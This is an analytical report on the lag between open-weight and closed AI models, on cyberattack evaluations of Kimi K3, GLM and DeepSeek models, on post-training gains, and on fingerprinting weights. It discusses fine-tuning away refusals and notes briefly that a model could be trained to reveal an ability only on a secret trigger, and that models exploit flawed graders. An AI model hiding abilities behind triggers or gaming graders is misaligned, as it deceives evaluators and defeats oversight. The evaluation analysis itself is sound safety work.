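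Lags also differ by skill. In September 2026, Epoch AI found open models about seven months behind at working out how to assemble IKEA furniture from photographs of it half-built. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than overall. AISI's range of 4 to 7 months for hacking covers two different kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as cryptography or reverse engineering, GLM-5.2 was four months behind and V4 Pro five. On attacks against simulated company networks, GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind.

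V4 Pro did worse than that on the networks, where it fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that had not been among the leaders in hacking even when it was new. V4 Pro's lag on long attacks was therefore more than seven months, outside the range in AISI's headline. AISI regards the network results as the weaker evidence because it has only a few networks and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to keep working through a long task as an agent.

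The estimates also differ in the models and dates they cover. CAISI's eight-month estimate is for a single model at its release, while Epoch AI's four-month estimate is an average over every day from January to May, including days when the best open model was already months old. Raschka's 64-day estimate is necessarily a low point, because a lag is shortest on the day of release.

The lag also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service on 23 October, 12 days before it published the weights, so the model was 52 days behind by the first date and 64 by the second. The 64-day figure is the right one for working out when weights with a given ability became available to everyone, but the 52-day figure is better for judging Moonshot.

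The measured lag depends on whether a closed model with restricted access counts as part of the frontier. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) count from that announcement in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They say that GLM-5.3 arrived within five months with the same kind of ability, building complete software attacks on its own. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and they compare a type of ability rather than a score. Counting from the first such model on general sale would give a shorter lag.

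Comparing scores over time is also difficult because the scale changes. Epoch AI refits its index as new results come in, which shifts old models' scores. OpenAI's o3 had 144 points in the October 2025 version and 147 in the May 2026 version. The average gap between open and closed models changed less, from 7 points to 8. Cloutier and colleagues argue that no fixed set of benchmarks can compare models across the whole period, because every benchmark is a product of its era.

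It is hard to say whether open models are catching up. AISI found that the lag in hacking shrank from 6–10 months to 4–7, but the 17-benchmark study found that the lag had been growing since DeepSeek R1 in January 2025. Epoch AI's estimate rose from three months to four, but that change is well within the first figure's margin of error, and Epoch changed its averaging method in between. About half a year is a reasonable summary of how far the best open models trail in general ability in mid-2026. The lag is shorter on public question-and-answer tests and longer on private or long ones, and a claim that it is only weeks needs unusually good evidence.

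### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Four days later, Shen (2026) reported in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts said the model could narrow the gap with the United States to within "weeks".

General indexes partly supported them. By Raschka's count, K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out on 27 July. GPT-5.5 had been released 95 days earlier, on 23 April, so K3 had presumably just reached that model's level. According to Mozilla, the best open model on 1 September was only three points behind the closed leader on another general index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

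The joint British and American evaluation of K3's hacking ability (UK AISI / CAISI), published on 23 July, produced very different results. It used both ExploitBench, the set of 41 browser flaws, and "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) |
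|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into a full exploit | not listed | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

A full exploit here means one that lets the attacker run any code on the target. Shen (2026) reports the 76% in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* and notes that the American models are unnamed. CAISI had measured 57% for Mythos Preview on the same benchmark earlier that month, so the leading group probably included newer models. Outsiders can't convert the gap into months without knowing which American models were tested, and the two institutes didn't give a figure.

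GPT-5.5 scored 41% on ExploitBench in CAISI's July results, and K3 scored 32%, even though the two were about level on Raschka's index. By this rough comparison, K3 was further behind in building exploits than in general ability, but much of the gap between its score and 76% comes from comparing it with the very newest models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* mentions one possible reason for K3's uneven performance, that Moonshot trained it mostly on a rival model's answers about other subjects.

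K3's score of zero out of 41 doesn't prove that it can never build a full exploit, because a model that succeeded on 7% of such flaws would still score zero about one time in twenty. The network test has a similar problem, because it had only ten runs. K3 took over the whole network in one of them, and the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. K3's true success rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 45%.

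The average of 17 steps describes how K3 usually performs, but its single success matters more for judging what the weights can do. That run shows that K3 can carry out an entire attack on a small, weakly defended network once someone has given it access and told it to attack. If its chance of success on each try is one in ten, it would succeed at least once in ten tries about 65% of the time.

The simulated network was easier to attack than real ones because it had no defenders, no security software, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route to the goal that its designers had built in. Repeated attempts would work poorly against a company that noticed the first one. These simplifications applied to every model, so they don't explain why K3 did worse than the American models.

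### Did the test get the most out of Kimi K3?

Security practitioners objected online that the network test was unfair to K3. Each run was limited to 100 million tokens, counting text the model reread as well as text it wrote. K3 uses a lot of tokens, so it may have reached the limit while still making progress. One critic thought the limit was equivalent to about 5 million tokens under other evaluators' counting rules and, from personal experience, ranked K3 above Opus 4.8 at hacking.

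The complaint is plausible, because CAISI's own token budgets for other tests barely count rereading. AISI also acknowledged that its set-up for the July tests of GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro probably underestimated open models slightly, because it had made no special effort to tune the tests for them.

Other evidence suggests that the effect is modest. AISI repeated its short hacking tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million per attempt, and the open models still matched the same closed ones. The repeat didn't cover K3 or the network test, but a tight budget could easily have affected the short tasks too. The objection also has little bearing on the 0 out of 41, which comes from the other benchmark.

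A limit on tokens is also only one way to make a comparison fair. Another is a limit on spending, which AISI's estimate of the lag doesn't consider. At list prices, a run of 100 million tokens on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so an attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reached similar conclusions with a different set-up, running K3 on its own servers. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open model to complete any of the firm's multi-stage attack scenarios, and that it recovered from setbacks in long sessions much better than GLM-5.2. On Irregular's hardest suite, which requires original research on real targets, K3 completed nothing, and the best closed models remained clearly ahead.

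Irregular's results also suggest that K3 trailed closed models by perhaps half a year in completing its first multi-stage scenarios, which is similar to the other estimates for hacking and much longer than a few weeks. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on these scenarios. Closed models first completed some in early 2026, and K3 did so no earlier than late July, when its weights came out.

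### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In July AISI had warned that the 4-to-7-month gap it had estimated between open models and the frontier might not last. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just shown some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever recorded, and nobody knew whether open models would make similar jumps.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the general index from Artificial Analysis, as Franzen (2026) reported on 24 October in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. In the same week, GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's general index, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Someone who relied only on the Artificial Analysis index could have announced that an open model had overtaken one of the leaders on Epoch AI's index. The lead was brief in any case. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of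 174 on Epoch AI's index, eight points above the previous Fable model, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, and the October issue together show. That gain was as large as the average gap between open and closed models in the spring.

The newest comparison of hacking ability is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December. AISI built three new simulated networks with stronger security than "The Last Ones", which removes one of the objections to the earlier test. K3.1 Pro performed about as well on them as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, although Moonshot had deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking skills. Neither model completed the hardest network. The lag is four or five months, and AISI judged that it had stayed about the same since July. By then, however, open models had reached a level that no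 model of any kind had shown before the spring.

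## What the same weights can do after further training

CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro applies only to the April preview. On 13 August DeepSeek released an update with the same design. In the company's own tests, the update solved 62.7% of the problems in DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark. The preview had solved 12.8%. A model's score at release can therefore be far below what its developer achieves with the same design within four months.

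Outsiders and developers can get more out of a published model in three ways:

- Better use of the weights as they are. The tester improves the prompts or the agent software, or allows more time and more tokens per task.
- Fine-tuning on a narrow skill. Someone trains the model a little further on tasks from one field, such as biology.
- Full post-training. Someone extends or repeats the whole post-training stage, across many fields.

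Further training changes the weights, but the resulting capabilities still count as part of what a release reveals, because anyone with the files can train from the released weights.

### More time on each task

Z.ai ran several models on ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks in exploiting software flaws, with limits of two and six hours per task. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the number of tasks solved rose with the longer limit from 29 to 39 for GLM-5.2, from 105 to 130 for GLM-5.3, and from 36 to 70 for Kimi K3.

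Kimi K3 probably gained more because it is slow. Z.ai timed the models by assuming that K3 writes 40 tokens a second and GLM-5.3 writes 115, so K3 can write about 860,000 tokens in six hours, roughly what GLM-5.3 can write in two. With these similar token budgets, K3 solved 70 tasks and GLM-5.3 solved 105. An evaluator who stopped K3 after two hours would have missed half of the tasks it solved in six.

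The same results show that further training can matter much more than a longer time limit. Raising the time limit from two hours to six added 10 tasks to GLM-5.2's total. Two months of further training, which produced GLM-5.3, added 76 at the two-hour limit.

### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, two months after it published GLM-5.2. Caixin's *Z.AI Pushes AI Model With Coding Edge to Rival Anthropic, Open AI* (2026) describes the new model as a bet on intensive post-training instead of a larger underlying model. Z.ai states on the model card that both models use the same base and that "every gain comes from post-training". Comparing the two models therefore nearly isolates the effect of post-training, because their size, design and first stage of training are the same. The claim that they share a base is Z.ai's own, although outsiders can look for signs of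 it in the files.

The method was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task in a simulated workspace called an environment, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Z.ai had already trained GLM-5.2 this way, but for GLM-5.3 it used more computing power and a larger, more varied set of environments. Constellation Research quotes the company as wanting tasks "more like real units of expert work" than coding exercises. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes one task in which the model had to find out why a machine-learning team's training pipeline had slowed down, speed it up, and prove that the output was no worse.

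Z.ai could not build enough environments by hand, so it had AI agents build them. A separate grader agent checked that each task was solvable before scoring any attempts. Z.ai wrote the graders without showing them the reference solution, and trusted a grader only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one. These checks matter because a model trained against a flawed grader learns to exploit the flaws.

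The gains Z.ai reports on its own page are large. GLM-5.2 scored 46.2% on DeepSWE and GLM-5.3 scored 66.9%. On AutomationBench, another test for agents, the score rose from 26.2% to 48.2%.

A developer can exaggerate an improvement by testing its old model carelessly. Z.ai doesn't seem to have done that on ExploitBench, the set of browser flaws. It reports a score of 24.4% for GLM-5.2, close to the 24% that the joint British and American evaluation found in July. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%.

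Outside testing also found an improvement, but a smaller one. On Artificial Analysis's general index, GLM-5.3 scored 60 points, 7 more than GLM-5.2. It also cost more to run, at 68 cents per task against 44. If both models had the same price per token, GLM-5.3 used about 50% more tokens per task, which may account for some of the 7 points. Post-training often teaches a model to work for longer, so the effects of training and running time are hard to separate completely.

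Knowledge hardly changed. GLM-5.3 scored about 92% on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, where CAISI had measured 91% for GLM-5.2.

### DeepSeek's updates to V4

DeepSeek updated both of its V4 models in the summer of 2026. The smaller one, V4 Flash, has 284 billion weights, of which 13 billion process each token. Its new version came out on 31 July. DeepSeek said it had retrained the model without changing its structure or size, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek puts V4-Flash API into public beta* (2026).

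*DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that V4 Flash's Artificial Analysis score rose from 40 points in April to 50 in August, and attributes most of the improvement to a new round of fine-tuning. The new score put V4 Flash above the April version of V4 Pro, which scored 44 and is more than five times as large. By August, an estimate of what DeepSeek could do with a 284-billion-weight model would have been much too low if it relied on the April scores.

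According to the article, DeepSeek first post-trained the V4 series by building a separate specialist model for each of more than ten fields, including mathematics, coding and agent work. It trained each specialist on examples and then by reinforcement learning. To combine them, it had a single model write its own answers to training prompts and trained it to bring each answer closer to what the relevant specialist would have written. DeepSeek has not explained what it did differently in the second round of post-training.

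V4 Pro followed two weeks later, and DeepSeek (2026) called it a major upgrade for agents. The table compares its gains with those of GLM-5.3, using each company's own tests. The "odds" columns show the factor by which the odds of success increased. CAISI's ability scale is based on this measure.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Odds | V4 Pro, April | V4 Pro, August | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
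| DeepSWE | 46.2 | 66.9 | ×2.4 | 12.8 | 62.7 | ×11.5 |
| AutomationBench | 26.2 | 48.2 | ×2.6 | 12.8 | 31.8 | ×3.2 |
| CyberGym (finding software flaws) | 77.2 | 84.5 | ×1.6 | 52.7 | 83.3 | ×4.5 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 81.0 | 88.2 | ×1.8 | 72.1 | 87.9 | ×2.8 |
| Toolathlon Verified (using tools) | 59.9 | 73.0 | ×1.8 | 55.9 | 74.1 | ×2.3 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 23.8 | 28.5 | ×1.3 | 16.5 | 25.7 | ×1.8 |
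| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | not listed | not listed | | 37.7 | 42.7 | ×1.2 |

The two companies' AutomationBench scores are not comparable. DeepSeek's model card, as copied by the software maker Unsloth, lists GLM-5.2 at 12.9% on a version labelled "public", less than half of Z.ai's figure for the same model. Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 also score much lower on DeepSeek's version, so the main cause is probably a difference in the test rather than poor handling of GLM-5.2.

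V4 Pro gained more than GLM-5.2 on every agent test in the table, but it also had more room to improve. Its preview version scored far below GLM-5.2 on DeepSWE, although CAISI had found the two models about equal on its own software tests. DeepSeek seems to have spent the summer partly on post-training that Z.ai had already done by June.

The evidence from DeepSeek is less conclusive than that from Z.ai. DeepSeek's model card describes the August model as built on the preview's structure, which doesn't rule out further work on the base model. The card also names the agent software used for the August model's coding tests, but doesn't make clear whether the preview was tested with the same software. The August files contain one new part, a small module that predicts several tokens at a time for the main model to check. This module makes the model faster but shouldn't make it more capable.

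An independent tester, Vals AI, measured a rise from 42.9% to 52.4% on its own index, so the improvement is real even if the DeepSWE scores are inflated.

Nobody knows whether another round of training would have raised V4 Pro's scores again. DeepSeek announced in September that it would retire the model and send its users to V4.1-Flash, a new model with 552 billion weights, according to PyTorchKR's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

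### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

Developers seldom publish how much narrow fine-tuning can add to a model's capabilities. OpenAI did so in August 2025, as it prepared to release its open-weight gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) estimated how capable an attacker could make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, in biology and hacking. Earlier open releases had mostly come with tests of how often the model refused dangerous requests, which reveal little about what it can do after retraining.

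The team imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but unable to build such a model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, the team used OpenAI's best internal training methods. It made a version that no longer refused requests, then trained one copy on biology tasks with a web browser and another on hacking challenges. It compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with three open models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

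The training helped a good deal in biology. The fine-tuned model still scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, and it beat o3 on that one by a single point. On tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it was about level with o3 on average and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. It was the strongest open model overall, usually by a small margin.

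Part of the gain came from the model no longer refusing to answer. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the version intended for release scored zero because it declined to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human experts, who scored about 20%. A tester who relied on the zero would have wrongly concluded that the model lacked the knowledge. A developer could in principle go further and train a model to show an ability only when the input contains a secret trigger, which ordinary tests might never find.

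The training did little to improve the model's hacking. The team trained it on 264 challenges and tested it on a separate, professional-level set. Its score rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. Every model scored zero on simulated networks unless it received hints. Three other methods, including letting the model choose the best of several possible next steps, added no more than four percentage points. The team estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

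gpt-oss failed because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early. These are general weaknesses in agent work, and OpenAI had already trained the model extensively as an agent, so further training on a few hundred hacking puzzles did little to fix them.

The study helped OpenAI decide to release the model, so the company had an interest in finding that the model's maximum capabilities were low. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated that maximum because their training sets were small and their agent software was simple. However, the team did not fine-tune the Chinese models used for comparison, so it underestimated their capabilities too, and gpt-oss may have added even less to what was already available than the scores suggest.

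Later models suggest that the hacking result doesn't hold generally. GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench through post-training alone, and Z.ai wrote that its hacking ability had grown faster than the company expected. Z.ai had included tasks that rewarded finding flaws, but the largest gains came in turning flaws into working attacks. It had also trained the model on long, realistic engineering work, which is where gpt-oss had failed. The two results are consistent if hacking ability depends heavily on being a good agent. A large programme of agent training may develop that skill in a way that a small amount of hacking practice won't, especially with a stronger base model.

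### How much a rival could get out of the weights

A rival that downloads GLM-5.2 does not get the environments in which Z.ai trained GLM-5.3, and Z.ai has not published the new training data either. In *How Chinese labs keep stride with the frontier*, Nathan Lambert (2026) doubts that distillation (training on a stronger model's answers) accounts for most of the improvement. He thinks a company can't use distillation to copy the environments, the systems for running them at scale, or the methods for combining them. He attributes Z.ai's success largely to skill.

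Labs can buy some of this, however. Lambert reports a growing trade in training environments, with American data companies selling to Chinese labs, though he is unsure how large it is. Z.ai's use of agents to build environments also suggests the work takes less human labour than it used to. Another leading lab in China or the United States could therefore probably match much of the gain from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, though it would usually prefer to spend the effort on its own model.

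A government testing office has fewer resources for this kind of training. The usual method for training all of a model's weights needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, compared with one byte to run the model in FP8. For GLM-5.2, that is about 12 terabytes, not counting memory for the text being processed. Training it would therefore take eleven servers with eight H200 chips each, while running it takes one. Methods that train only a small set of added weights need less memory, but they may not reproduce a gain as broad as Z.ai's. Even matching the attacker OpenAI imagined, who has a budget of a million dollars or more for one model, would strain an office like CAISI, whose entire budget is $10 million a year.

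Few members of the public seem to train released weights further. Hugging Face's page for GLM-5.3 shows about 410,000 downloads in a month and lists 37 versions compressed to run on less hardware, but only three fine-tuned versions. Companies and intelligence agencies would be unlikely to upload their own versions, so the count is weak evidence of how much fine-tuning they do.

Most outsiders can use better prompts, better software and more running time, and those with money and expertise can do narrow fine-tuning. Full post-training on the scale of GLM-5.3 is feasible mainly for companies that already build leading models, which limits what a small criminal group could do with the June files. Z.ai didn't face this limit because it had the tasks, data and chips, and an analyst assessing what Z.ai could do in June should account for all three.

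### How much to add to a release-day score

Across the six agent tests in the table, post-training multiplied GLM-5.2's odds of success by 1.3 to 2.6. For V4 Pro, which started as a preview, the factor was 1.8 to 4.5 on five tests and more than 11 on DeepSWE. As a rough estimate, a finished model that scores 50% on an agent test at release might reach 56 to 72% after a few more months of training by its developer. A preview with the same score might reach 64 to 82%, and occasionally more.

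These factors can be converted into time using CAISI's scale, on which 400 points represent a tenfold rise in the odds. CAISI's figures implied that the American frontier was gaining about 58 points a month in the spring of 2026. At that rate, GLM-5.3's gains were equal to between three weeks and three months of progress at the American frontier, depending on the test. V4 Pro's gains were equal to roughly two to four and a half months, except on DeepSWE, where they were equal to roughly seven. The conversion is crude because it applies a scale for single tasks to averages over whole benchmarks, which tends to make gains look too small.

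Other biases make the gains look too big. Companies publish an update when the training has worked, so failed attempts are missing from the sample. They also choose which tests to report, and Lambert notes that many buy training data aimed at the benchmarks where they are behind. A reasonable margin for agent work, including hacking, is two or three months for a finished release and four or five for a preview. For knowledge and short-answer science questions, it should be less than a month, since V4 Pro's odds on Humanity's Last Exam without tools rose by only a fifth.

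This margin applies to the model's own ability. An analyst can't simply subtract it from the eight months by which V4 Pro trailed the American frontier, because American developers can train their released models further too.

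## What the files show about design and origin

An engineer can read the design of DeepSeek V4 Pro or Kimi K3 on a laptop. The configuration file contains much of it, and each weight file starts with a header that lists the name and shape of every matrix in that file. An engineer can also compare two models' weights to find out whether one developer started from the other's model.

### Size and experts

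In a mixture-of-experts model, most of the weights belong to the experts, which are small parallel sub-networks within a layer. For each token, a router scores the experts and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. V4 Pro has 384 experts in each of its 61 layers. In each layer, a token goes to six of them and to one shared expert that processes every token.

An engineer can check the advertised size from these numbers. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, each expert works with vectors of 7,168 numbers and has an inner width of 3,072. An expert of this type has three matrices, so V4 Pro's experts hold

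3 × 7,168 × 3,072 × 384 × 61 ≈ 1.55 trillion weights

which is nearly all of the model's 1.6 trillion. K3 has 896 experts in 92 of its 93 layers, and each is half the size of one of V4 Pro's. The same calculation gives 2.72 trillion weights, out of 2.8 trillion.

The number of weights that process each token is harder to guess without the documentation. Before Moonshot published K3's weights, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* estimated it at 50 billion, which is 2.8 trillion multiplied by 16/896, the share of experts in use. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, gives 104 billion, because every token also passes through the attention layers, the shared experts and other common parts. K3 therefore needs roughly twice as much computation per token as the early estimate implied, and about twice as much as V4 Pro.

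| | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Total weights | 2.8 trillion | 1.6 trillion |
| Weights active per token | 104 billion | 49 billion |
| Layers | 93 | 61 |
| Experts per layer | 896, of which 16 active | 384, of which 6 active |
| Shared experts per layer | 2 | 1 |
| Attention | 69 layers with a fixed-size memory, 24 with full attention | two kinds of compressed attention, alternating |
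| Links between layers | Attention Residuals | four parallel streams |
| Longest input | 1,048,576 tokens | 1 million tokens |
| Number format | 4-bit weights | 4-bit expert weights |

V4 Pro's first stage of training took an estimated total of about 10^25 operations, using the usual rule of six operations per active weight per token. This estimate relies on DeepSeek's report for the count of 33 trillion training tokens, which can't be determined from the files alone.

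### Two ways to read a million tokens

Attention is the part of a model that lets each token use information from earlier ones. In the standard design, the model compares every token with all the tokens before it, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation. Moonshot and DeepSeek both wanted their models to accept a million tokens, and they reduced this computation in different ways.

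Three-quarters of K3's attention layers use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which replaces the growing record of earlier tokens with a memory of fixed size. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gives the update as

u = β (v − (D S)ᵀ k)

S_new = D S + k uᵀ

S is the memory, a square table of numbers, and D makes its contents fade at a rate that varies by row. The new token supplies a key k, which works like a label, and a value v to store under it. The layer looks up what the faded memory returns for that key, finds how far it is from v, and writes back a fraction β of the difference. The work per token stays the same however long the text is, but a memory of fixed size loses detail. Moonshot therefore followed every three KDA layers with one that can attend to the whole text.

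DeepSeek kept a record of earlier text that grows with length, but compressed it. One kind of layer in V4 Pro merges every four tokens into one entry and reads only the 1,024 entries that look most relevant. The other kind merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the entries, about 8,000 for a million-token text. Both also read the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. DeepSeek reports that at a million tokens, V4 Pro uses 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10% as much memory for earlier text.

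The context length in a configuration file is only a limit on how much text the model will accept. Testers would have to check whether K3 can find and use a detail 900,000 tokens back.

### Number formats and chips

Both developers trained their models to work with four-bit weights. Moonshot did so throughout post-training, so K3's small files contain the model as Moonshot intended it to run, and testers who use them don't lose accuracy from a third party rounding the weights.

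For now, V4's four-bit weights mainly save memory. DeepSeek notes that current chips multiply them by eight-bit numbers no faster than they multiply two eight-bit numbers, though future chips could be a third more efficient. DeepSeek also tested its software for spreading experts across chips, using both Nvidia and Huawei Ascend hardware. By April 2026 it could evidently run an important part of the system on Chinese chips, but the test doesn't show which chips it used to train V4.

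Moonshot designed K3 for large installations. Although the model fits on two eight-chip servers, the launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends groups of 64 or more chips with fast connections between them. According to the model card's footnotes, Moonshot ran some benchmarks on Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, instead of the H100 used in the official set-up.

### Attention Residuals and the 20% saving

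In most language models, each layer adds its output to a running total and passes the total on:

x_next = x + f(x)

By layer 93, the contribution of an early layer is a small part of a large sum. Attention Residuals let a layer choose among earlier results instead. Each layer ℓ has a learned list of numbers w_ℓ, called a query, which it compares with the earlier results v_i (rescaled to a common size) to get weights α_i that add up to one. Its input is then

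h_ℓ = Σ α_i v_i

Letting each layer select from all earlier layers would require moving too much data between chips, so Moonshot grouped K3's 93 layers into eight blocks. Each layer selects from the totals of finished blocks, the running total of its own block, and the original input.

Outsiders can find these queries in the weights. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) counts 187 of them, two for each layer and one for the final output. One of the 187 has no effect, because the first layer has only one source to choose from.

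According to SemiAnalysis, the block version of Attention Residuals is 1.25 times as compute-efficient as the standard design, so a model that uses it should need 20% less computation to reach the same quality (1/1.25 = 0.8). Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that the method adds about 4% overhead in training and 2% in running the model. If the 20% doesn't already include the training overhead, the net saving is about 17%.

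Nobody can use K3's files to confirm the saving, because that would take a second K3 trained without Attention Residuals. Experiments on smaller models have had mixed results. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that the block version improved prediction slightly on models of 5 to 15 billion weights and added about three points on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge. In *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026), an 8-billion-weight model did worse with Attention Residuals than without, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 18.6 against 17.4. However, that paper proposes a rival method, and its training run was very short, at about 1.3 billion tokens. The technique probably helps, but the 20% figure is Moonshot's own measurement, made under its own conditions.

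DeepSeek changed the same part of the network differently. V4 carries four parallel running totals between layers and mixes them at each step. The mixing weights are never negative, and each row and column of the weight matrix sums to one, which stops the signal from growing as it passes through the layers. DeepSeek had found that training often became unstable without this constraint.

### What rivals can copy

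A released design shows that the team had mastered its techniques by the release date. Moonshot had tried KDA in Kimi Linear, a model with 48 billion weights. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) finds the same attention layout in the configuration file of K3, which is 58 times the size of Kimi Linear. By July 2026, Moonshot could therefore make the technique work in a very large model. The paper also mentions a model with 2.4 trillion weights that its developer previewed in July without disclosing the attention layout, so outsiders could not make the same judgement about that company.

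Competitors reuse published designs quickly:

- Moonshot replaced the 24 full-attention layers of K3 with DeepSeek's sparse attention in Kimi K3.1 Pro. Each of those layers now reads at most 2,048 selected positions.
- Z.ai combined Moonshot's KDA with DeepSeek's sparse attention and four parallel streams in a smaller model, according to Raschka, in *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*.
- The developers of A.X K2, a model for the South Korean government's "sovereign AI" project, used a DeepSeek attention design and chose the number of attention heads partly from Moonshot's published findings, as the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) explains.

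The design is only part of what made K3 good. Its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), claims about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of Kimi K2 and credits both the new architecture and "refined training and data recipes". The download doesn't include the data. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, from the newsletter genaiassembling, Moonshot's post-training used nine teacher models, one for each combination of three fields and three levels of reasoning effort, and merged their skills into one model. Training and evaluation used 51.2 million temporary virtual machines. As with GLM-5.3, a rival could copy the plan but would need its own tasks and machines.

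Some training techniques leave no obvious trace in the weights. V4's training suffered sudden jumps in error, which DeepSeek controlled partly by choosing each token's experts with a slightly older copy of the model's weights. DeepSeek admits that it doesn't fully understand why this works. Outsiders know about the method because DeepSeek described it.

The files also reveal little about the developer's next model. DeepSeek's September model, V4.1-Flash, has a 20-layer encoder, a 20-layer decoder and a new version of the company's sparse attention, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). An analyst with only V4's files could not have known that DeepSeek would choose this design.

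### How much design reveals about capability

A model's size only weakly predicts its ability, even within one company. DeepSeek's V4 Flash base model has less than half as many weights as the older V3.2 base model, which has 671 billion. In DeepSeek's own tests, the smaller model scored higher on 17 of 24 benchmarks. K3 has almost four times as many weights as GLM-5.3, which comes from another company, but its 67.5% score on DeepSWE was less than a point higher.

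Two models with the same design can also differ greatly. An analyst who compared only dimensions would have missed the gains that V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 made through further training. DeepSeek relied on reasoning test scores to estimate, in its V4 report, that the model trailed the frontier by three to six months.

Direct testing is therefore much better evidence than design of what a model can do. Design is more useful for estimating what the model costs to run, who has the hardware for it, and how much the developer knows about building models. The last estimate assumes the developer trained the model itself, which outsiders can sometimes check.

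### Finding a model's parent

A.X K2 and V4 Pro both have 61 layers and a width of 7,168, but anyone can choose those dimensions, so the match is not evidence of copied weights. The values of the weights are much more distinctive. Training normally starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with different values even if their designs are identical. Fine-tuning changes the values only slightly.

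A simple measure of the resemblance is the cosine similarity. Write the weights of two models as long lists a and b, in the same order, and calculate

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if the lists are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) compared a compressed copy of Mistral-7B, a French open model, with the original and got 0.998. The copy scored 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

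This comparison works well for copies and lightly retrained models. It becomes less reliable after long retraining, and it needs matrices of the same shape. The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model centered on a cruder measure that should remain reliable after larger changes to a model.

### The Pangu dispute

On 30 June 2025 Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model it said it had trained on its own Ascend chips. Within days a group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had built the model from Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Qwen2.5-14B isn't a mixture of experts, but a developer can turn an ordinary model into one by copying parts of it to serve as experts and then training it further, a method called upcycling.

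In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each layer's four attention matrices, which measures how widely the weights are spread. Plotting these values from the first layer to the last gives four curves per model. The team rescaled the curves to a common mean and spread, then calculated the correlation between the two models' curves, which measures how closely they rise and fall together. A correlation of 1 means that the rescaled curves match perfectly.

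The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs of the twelve models compared had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. The curves also stayed similar when Alibaba turned a small Qwen model into a mixture of experts, an acknowledged case of upcycling.

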